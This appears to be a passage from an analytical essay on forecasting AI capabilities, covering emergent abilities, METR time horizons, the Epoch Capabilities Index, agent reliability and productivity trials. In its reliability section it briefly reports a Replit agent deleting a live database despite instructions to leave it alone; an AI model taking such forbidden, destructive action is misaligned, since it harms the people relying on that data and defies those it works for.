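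The order of events fits the curve view fairly well. An AI reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before gold, and Christiano had said that silver or bronze would not surprise him. The bet shows that he underestimated the pace of progress, but not that progress came in a jump.

### Jumps in the history of other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for past jumps in technology. It extended each technology's earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and measured how many years ahead of that trend each new record came. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that, across 38 trends, ten events clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. They include nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. On average, jumps of this size accounted for about 14% of all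 the progress in a trend.

The true share for technology in general is probably lower, because the group picked trends that it thought might contain jumps. A century is also an awkward unit for AI, since it would amount to 171 doublings on METR's chart at one doubling every seven months. A jump equal to two or three years of progress would ruin a forecast for 2030, but the study counted only jumps of ten years or more.

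Its case histories are more useful than its totals because some of them show how steady progress can produce a jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2021) counts this as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903. They could not set an Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were far faster than ships. The jump would have surprised someone who plotted only ocean crossings, but it could have been predicted by also plotting the range and speed of aeroplanes.

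Whether a jump exists can also depend on the curve chosen for comparison. Compared with a straight line or an exponential, the size of British warships jumped ahead by ten or more years of expected progress at least six times on each of two measures. None of these jumps remain if the trend is a hyperbola, which accelerates towards a limit date.

Grace also noticed that the rate of progress often changed when a jump occurred. Fifteen of the 38 trends had sharp changes in rate, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees an AI result far above trend should expect faster progress afterwards as well as a higher starting point. The only two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 program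 that made neural networks popular for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Language models seemed to provide better examples of jumps in AI. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted published test results against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model.

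On a test of short sums, the GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. GPT-3 failed at every size on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but was trained with about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3, later scored above chance.

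In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules had created most of these jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that it gets each token right with probability *p*, that the answer has *L* tokens, and that the errors are independent. Under a rule that gives a point only if every token is right:

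chance of scoring = *p*^*L*

The table applies this to an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70%, it makes steadily fewer errors, but its all-or-nothing score hardly changes. From 80% to 99%, that score rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will usually score zero on 100 questions and so appear to have no ability.

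Schaeffer and his coauthors checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits, the models improved smoothly with size. Even the small models scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule once the researchers added many more questions. They then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claims came from two of the 39 scoring rules. One was the all-or-nothing rule. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives a point only when the model rates the correct option as the most probable, so a tiny shift in probability can change the score from zero to one.

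Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility. They found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

### What later work found

Later experiments found sharp changes that did not depend on the scoring rule. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size stayed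 at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. On the two sets of exam questions, the probability that each model gave the correct answer, which can change by any small amount, showed the same threshold.

These curves stay flat for a long stretch and then slope upward. Forecasters can extrapolate once a model has reached the slope, but test results from the flat stretch contain no information about when improvement will begin.

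Chance in training is another source of jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points (seeds). On some tasks, the runs split into a group that learned the skill well and a group that hardly learned it at all. The chance of learning it well rose continuously with model size.

For example, suppose that a training run scores 95% if it learns the skill and 5% if it does not, and that the share of runs that learn it is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four model sizes. Averaged over many runs, the scores are 14%, 32%, 59% and 86%, which is a fairly smooth climb. But someone who trains one model at each size might see 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%. A company that can afford only one training run at the largest size also sees a single result there instead of the average.

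*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that individual abilities also appear suddenly, and at random times, within one training run, even as the overall loss falls smoothly. One hypothesis is that a model learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly, and the sum of these small jumps looks like a smooth curve. This makes broad averages much easier to forecast than particular abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, argues that if an ability can appear after a small increase in training, safety tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one.

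Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right about many of the original examples, but their explanation does not cover every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, discusses whether an ability counts as emergent if it jumps on one measure but climbs smoothly on another. For a forecaster, the answer depends on what the forecast is for. A user who needs a completely correct answer cares about the all-or-nothing score, even if a different score would be easier to predict.

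### A slope in the average and a jump for the user

Agent tasks are usually marked pass or fail, so the same effect should appear in METR's data. An agent's fitted curve shows how quickly success on tasks of a fixed length rises as the horizon grows. On METR's first suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These horizons are 2.45 doublings apart, and the log-odds of 50% and 80% success differ by 1.39, so each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.57 to the log-odds of success at a fixed task length.

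Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% means raising the log-odds from −2.20 to +2.20, an increase of 4.39. At 0.565 per doubling, that takes about 7.8 doublings, or about 31 months if each doubling takes four months. The table tracks a set of eight-hour tasks.

| Average success on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed | Months since 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 minutes | 0 |
| 25% | 2 hours 5 minutes | 8 |
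| 50% | 8 hours | 16 |
| 75% | 31 hours | 23 |
| 90% | 119 hours | 31 |

With a doubling time of seven months, the same increase would take about four and a half years. The calculation assumes that later models have the same slope as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for this assumption. On 11 of 12 measures, a version of METR's formula with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than the version with a separate slope for each model.

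An agent's success rate on a single task can rise much faster than its average across tasks, because its repeated runs on one task usually all succeed or all fail. If a dozen eight-hour tasks each go from certain failure to certain success with one new model, but at different dates spread over the 31 months, the average climbs gradually. A user who cares about only one task may see two years of failure and then a sudden success, and conclude that the new model is a breakthrough.

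The same slope gives a rough test for a real jump. One doubling of the horizon raises average success on tasks of a fixed length by at most 14 percentage points, from 43% to 57%. A model released four months after its predecessor that raised the average by 40 points would be far above the curve.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A forecaster who wants a broad average can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's tasks. Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The formula is:

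log-odds of the expected score = *s* × (*C* − *D*)

A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores together. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If an old model shares some benchmarks with a newer one, and the newer one shares others with the latest, all three can be placed on one scale. The index can therefore continue after individual benchmarks saturate, provided that harder ones replace them in time.

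The size of a point on Epoch's scale is arbitrary. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR ties ability to human working time, while Epoch does not tie it to any outside quantity. This lets Epoch include many kinds of tests, but "150 points" does not correspond directly to an amount of work.

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. The faster rate has continued, with a rise of about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra.

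The most likely cause of the change is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The estimated date of the change is April, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. But that estimate is rough, because fitting two joined straight lines to scores that rise suddenly tends to place the join before the rise. The timing makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since other things also changed in 2024.

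### Reasoning models, Claude Mythos Preview and ARC-AGI-3

Reasoning models changed the slope of the trend more clearly than its level. After a single jump, the index would have gone back to rising about eight points a year, but it has kept the faster pace for more than two years. This resembles the historical cases in which a new technology brought a new rate of progress.

Even so, a forecaster who extended the earlier trend from April 2024 to September 2026 would have been about 17 points too low, or roughly two years of progress at the old rate. A change of slope can cause an error like this without any single large jump. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend as well as extend it. METR's evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic is one sign that the slope may already be changing again.

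Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, looked like a jump to many people. Its measured horizon was at least 16 hours, the limit of METR's suite, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The result fits the curve, because at one doubling every four months, a model two months newer than Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 17 hours. It also fits a large jump, because a true horizon of 60 hours might have produced the same result.

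The strongest recent case for jumps is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model scored 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March 2026. According to the foundation's later results pages, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, on the standard harness used for comparisons.

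ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, which is far too fast for the slope in METR's data. If the scores behaved like success rates on tasks of one length, the rise would take about ten doublings of the time horizon, or 41 months at four months per doubling.

A steady rise in general ability could still have caused this, if scores on the benchmark rise unusually steeply with ability. The next table applies Epoch's formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150. Ability rises 5 points from each row to the next, which takes four months at 15 points a year.

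| Ability on the index | Score on a gradual benchmark (*s* = 0.1) | Score on a steep benchmark (*s* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | less than 0.1% |
| 145 | 38% | 2% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 155 | 62% | 98% |
| 160 | 73% | more than 99.9% |

Fitting ARC-AGI-3's results to the overall trend would require a steepness of about 0.8. This is plausible because the benchmark's games all require the same skill, learning an unfamiliar system by experiment. An agent that acquires this skill should improve on most games at once. METR's tasks are more varied, so agents master them at different times. Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of game once the benchmark was public, which would make scores rise faster than general ability.

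The three scores fall close to a straight line when converted to log-odds, rising about one unit a month from March to July and again from July to September. But three points from different companies' models are weak evidence for any curve. Nobody could have drawn this one in March, because every model scored near zero and there was no way to estimate how steeply scores on the benchmark would rise. Yudkowsky's argument applies well here, because forecasters could fit a smooth curve only after the scores had risen.

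A change of harness alone can produce a jump in scores. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested it with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's record of its work, and it scored 99.9%. Someone who compared that figure with the 0.5% from March would count the change of harness as growth in the model's ability.

The ECI barely changes after such events, because it averages over many benchmarks. Its smoothness since 2024 is good evidence that broad ability can be extrapolated for a year or so at a time, but weak evidence about any one skill. In early 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have given a narrow range for Astra's ECI score, but would have needed a range from near zero to near 100% for its ARC-AGI-3 score.

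## How far does reliability lag behind occasional success?

An agent that completes half of its tasks saves work only if someone can quickly tell which half it completed. Suppose a task takes a person an hour. The person lets the agent try first, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent failed. If the check takes six minutes, the person spends an average of 6 + 0.5 × 60 = 36 minutes per task, so the agent saves 24 minutes. If the check takes 30 minutes, the agent saves nothing. Leaving aside the price of running it, the agent is worth using when the checking time, as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand, is less than the agent's success rate.

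Many programming tasks meet this condition because software can test the result in seconds. A legal memo may not, since finding one missed exception can take almost as long as writing the memo.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, think coding assistants spread despite their errors because a person reviews each suggestion before it takes effect. Nobody reviews a refund before a customer-service agent issues it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may therefore be a good assistant but unfit to work alone. The severity of a failure matters too. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to leave it alone.

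### Retrying, and succeeding every time

When results are easy to check, an agent can also retry failed tasks. But repeated runs on the same task usually have the same outcome, so retries help less than they would if attempts were independent. With independent attempts, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. The table compares independent attempts with the split METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours, assuming a 50% success rate on tasks with mixed outcomes.

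| Result of five attempts | Independent attempts | One third always, one third never, one third mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| At least one succeeds (pass@5) | 97% | 66% |
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 3% | 34% |

The measure pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests. A high pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, but a company whose agent handles the same request every day without review needs a high pass^k. Both measures are averaged over tasks, so if two agents have the same average success rate, one that reliably succeeds on some tasks and fails on the rest has a much higher pass^k than one that might fail on any task.

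### A constant chance of failure per minute

Forecasters would like to calculate high-reliability horizons from the 50% horizon, which is easier to measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do so. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. This chance is called the hazard rate. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is the half-life:

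chance of success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many steps, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

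Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 42 seconds |

When Ord wrote, the best agent on METR's tasks was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. His formula implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15 minutes. He considered the two figures close enough, given the noise in the data.

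The formula fitted Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. The model's 50% horizon on METR's first suite was 289 minutes, from which the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. On the larger second suite, the formula gives 103 minutes, but METR measured 42. In both cases, the formula overestimated the model's success rate on shorter tasks.

### Why the decline is not exponential

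One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, but its half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 50% on three-hour tasks, so a single hazard for all tasks would imply an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The actual horizon is about 40 minutes, because the agent often fails the difficult tasks even when they are short. On 12-hour tasks it succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 6% under a single hazard, because it still completes many of the easy ones.

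The other explanation is that the hazard really does fall during a task. An agent may be most likely to fail early, by misreading the instructions or choosing a bad approach, and less likely to fail once it reaches work it can do.

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

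chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord was persuaded by the finding that *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The values clustered around 0.6, which implies an 80% horizon of 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 on the second suite, that would be 48 minutes, much closer to the measured 42.

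Both explanations produce a *k* below 1, so we can't tell from *k* alone which is right. The repeated runs are evidence for the explanation that tasks differ. If GPT-5 had the same 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, all six runs on a task would have the same outcome only 3% of the time, but METR found that they did on about two-thirds of tasks.

The cause of the falling hazard matters when designing a system of agents. The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. With *k* at 0.6, splitting a task with a 50% chance of success into two equal halves would reduce the chance to 40%. But if the hazard falls only because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, handing work to a new agent does not lower the chance of success.

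People's success rates also fall more slowly than a constant hazard implies. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord wrote 6.25%, but that halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, and his own rule is to square the rate.) Ord reports a *k* of about 0.37 for people. People may be better at correcting mistakes, but the figure also combines people of different ability, which lowers *k* just as combining different tasks does.

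This makes 80% success a stricter standard on a long task than on a short one, even for people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's fixed success rates therefore probably understate progress towards human-level performance. It estimated that agents would reach that level in early 2026, or in late 2026 with a stronger human comparison. Its author does not consider the human data good enough for an accurate prediction.

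### The 80% horizon since 2023

METR has published an 80% horizon for most of the models it has tested. The table gives a selection from its second suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio of 80% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 0.17 |
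| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 24 minutes | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.26 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at most 0.19 |

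All of these ratios are below 0.32, the ratio under the constant-hazard model. They have not steadily risen or fallen, so the 80% and 50% horizons have grown at about the same pace. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled 8.2 times in 37 months, or once every 4.5 months, and the 50% horizon doubled at least 8.1 times. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon doubled every 5.1 months and the 50% horizon every 4.6 months. METR's original study also found almost equal doubling times, 213 days at 80% and 212 days at 50%.

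The choice of success rate can change which model looks better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon was half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon was longer. A buyer who ranked them by the 50% horizon, METR's headline figure, would have chosen Opus 4.6, which was less reliable on tasks of about an hour.

In his 2025 essay, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did. The best 50% horizon passed three hours with GPT-5, and the best 80% horizon did so eight months later with Mythos Preview. At one hour, the lag was 12 months. The forecast was roughly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. The 80% horizon was about 2.6 doublings behind the 50% horizon, rather than the 1.6 he assumed, and each doubling took about four months rather than seven.

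Part of the growth in the 80% horizon may have been unusually easy. Between September 2024 and August 2025, the best horizon rose from 3 minutes to 32, and Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models over almost exactly this range. If that had been the main cause, growth should have slowed afterwards. Instead, the best horizon rose to 186 minutes over the next eight months, although the last increase is based on a single model.

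### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon. An agent whose true success rate was just under 99% would have about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tasks in a row, so even 299 straight passes would barely establish 99% reliability at a single task length. METR's second suite has only 228 tasks, ranging from seconds to more than a day. Running each task six times helps little, because repeated runs of the same task usually have the same outcome.

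Faulty tasks are the other obstacle, because they limit the highest possible score. If three of the 228 tasks had broken marking programs, a perfect agent would score 98.7% and would have no 99% horizon. Such faults are common in published benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability

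Rabanser and colleagues argue that a success rate leaves out much of what engineers mean by reliability. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 measures to cover them.

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time it attempts a task.
- Robustness is how much of its success rate survives when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request.
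- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on the tasks that it gets right.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks a rule, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how severe the violations are.

Their measure of outcome consistency for one task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures repeatability. An agent that goes from always failing a task to completing it four times in five therefore becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36.

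The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of the 26 τ-bench tasks and at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers also wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of data, and asked each agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, so results might vary more between runs in normal use.

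Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

Reliability improved on some measures but not others. Most agents handled failed tools and altered formats well, but several did much worse on GAIA when the questions were simply reworded. Newer models, particularly Anthropic's, were better at estimating their overall success rate. They were not generally better at identifying which of their GAIA answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct results from incorrect ones. Rule violations became much rarer, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common kind.

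Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The Princeton team's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. The first version of the study, in February 2026, covered 14 models and, according to Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, more than 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version corrects a mistake that readers found in the calculation of outcome consistency, and still finds only small gains in reliability. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, 2026), which tested 10 models on long tasks, also recommends measuring reliability alongside capability.

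These results differ from METR's, in which the 80% horizon grew about 300-fold in three years, because the two measure different things. METR's 80% horizon rises whenever agents succeed more often on tasks of a given length. The Princeton team designed its measures to exclude such gains and capture how an agent behaves at whatever accuracy it has. Ord found a similar pattern in METR's data, where newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task but *k* hardly changed. Agents have become dependable on much longer tasks, but as tasks get longer, their success still falls from near-certain to occasional about as gradually as before.

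The reliability score weights its three parts equally, which is a matter of judgement, and it penalises varied methods even when every method works. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction between accuracy and reliability is unnecessary at 100% accuracy, where an agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from that level. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks is easier to manage than one that fails a different tenth each week.

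### From 80% to 99% on an eight-hour task

Under the constant-hazard model, the 80% horizon is about 22 times as long as the 99% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.99)). An agent that completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time therefore needs its horizon to double 4.5 more times to complete them 99% of the time. That takes 18 months if each doubling takes four months, and 31 months if each takes seven.

Other curves give longer waits. The dates below start from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in April 2026 and allow time for the 1.4 doublings needed to bring it to eight hours.

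| Curve | Doublings from 80% to 99% | Date of 99% at four months per doubling | Date of 99% at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4.5 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| METR's curve, with the slope for Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.8 | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | 7.5 | March 2029 | June 2031 |

The constant-hazard row is the least credible, because that model has already overestimated the 80% horizons. The data are not enough to tell which of the other two is better. METR's curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the falling-hazard curve because he finds its mechanism more plausible. The two curves nearly agree at 80% in the table, but Ord reports that at 99% the falling-hazard horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's, a difference of 4.3 doublings. He calls horizons at the 99% level "deeply uncertain".

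All three rows also depend on the assumption that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the others, which nobody has measured. It would grow more slowly if some failures had nothing to do with task length. For example, an agent that misunderstands one request in 50 cannot exceed a 98% success rate on tasks of any length, so its 99% horizon would stay at zero even if its 50% horizon kept doubling.

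## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Time horizons and success rates measure what an agent can complete by itself, but not the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and fixing the result. A forecast of usefulness can therefore be wrong even if the capability forecast it was based on was right. To test usefulness, researchers need to run experiments with people or examine records of their work.

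### The developer trial of 2025

METR ran such an experiment in early 2025 and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, from large open-source projects (ones whose code is public) that they had contributed to for years. The jobs took about two hours on average. METR randomly assigned each job to be done with or without access to AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

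METR also collected forecasts from the developers, from economists and from machine-learning experts. The table applies each forecast to a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 (102–139) |

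All three groups expected AI to save time, and it cost time. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

The developers in METR's study knew their projects very well, so an AI assistant had less to offer them, and it often lacked the unwritten knowledge that the work required. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. METR did not conclude that AI slows down most programmers.

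The trial is still a fair test of the forecasts, which were about this particular setting. It also shows the difference between capability and usefulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of METR's one-hour test tasks, but experts took longer to do their own work with access to the model than without it.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February 2026 it estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and the one for returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

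METR thought the true savings were probably larger because, according to its progress report for that month, developers were holding back jobs specifically because they expected AI to speed them up. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's jobs and makes no difference to the rest. If all the jobs take equally long without AI, the true saving is 25%, but a developer who submits only the jobs AI doesn't speed up will appear to save nothing. Many developers were also running agents on several jobs at once, so the time spent on one job no longer measured the benefit.

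Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's own estimates. METR's *Featured Research* page summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the gain is so large, and the developer trial suggests how large the error could be. The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were actually working at 0.84 times, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the survey overstated their gains by as much, the true multiple would be between 0.9 and 1.3. This is only a rough guide, because value is not the same as speed and people may have become better judges since 2025.

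Researchers can compare how fast people work with two different AI models without asking anyone to work without AI. In a METR pilot reported on 30 November 2026, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. A series of such comparisons could show whether newer models keep becoming more useful, but not how much time any of them saves compared with working without AI, which a forecast of AI's effect on output would need.

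### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

Automated tests check less than a human reviewer would. In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from the projects in the developer trial. The agent's code passed the project's own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that a maintainer could accept none of it without changes. The usual problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and code below the project's standard. Code that passed the tests still needed an average of 20 to 30 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

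The same attempts count as 38% successful in a forecast about passing tests and 0% successful in a forecast about acceptable code. The sample was small. Even if the true acceptance rate were 15%, there would be about a 5% chance that all 18 attempts were rejected. Rejected code can also be useful if the developer trusts it enough to build on it.

Human marking also lets researchers test work outside programming. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report to a police chief on buying new rifles. Experts then compared the work of models and people without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in nearly every sector, and the win rate of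 OpenAI's models had risen from about 10% to 35% in a year.

A month later the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a test on whole freelance projects, including game development, product design and data analysis. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of its projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%.

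In two tests of professional work a month apart, models thus nearly matched professionals on GDPval but failed almost completely on the freelance test. GDPval tasks included all the necessary background, and Transformer notes that models did less well in occupations where people build up knowledge slowly or have to work out what a client really wants. The freelance test required a complete project that met a fixed standard, while a GDPval answer only had to compare well with a person's. Both tests used models that have since been replaced, so the scores are out of date, but a forecast that AI will "match professionals" still needs to specify the kind of test.

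Neither test measures the extra work that bad output creates for whoever receives it. Jones also cites a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. In the previous month, 40% had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. A study that times only the sender would show this as time saved, because it would leave out the time spent redoing the work.

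### Work that calls for judgement

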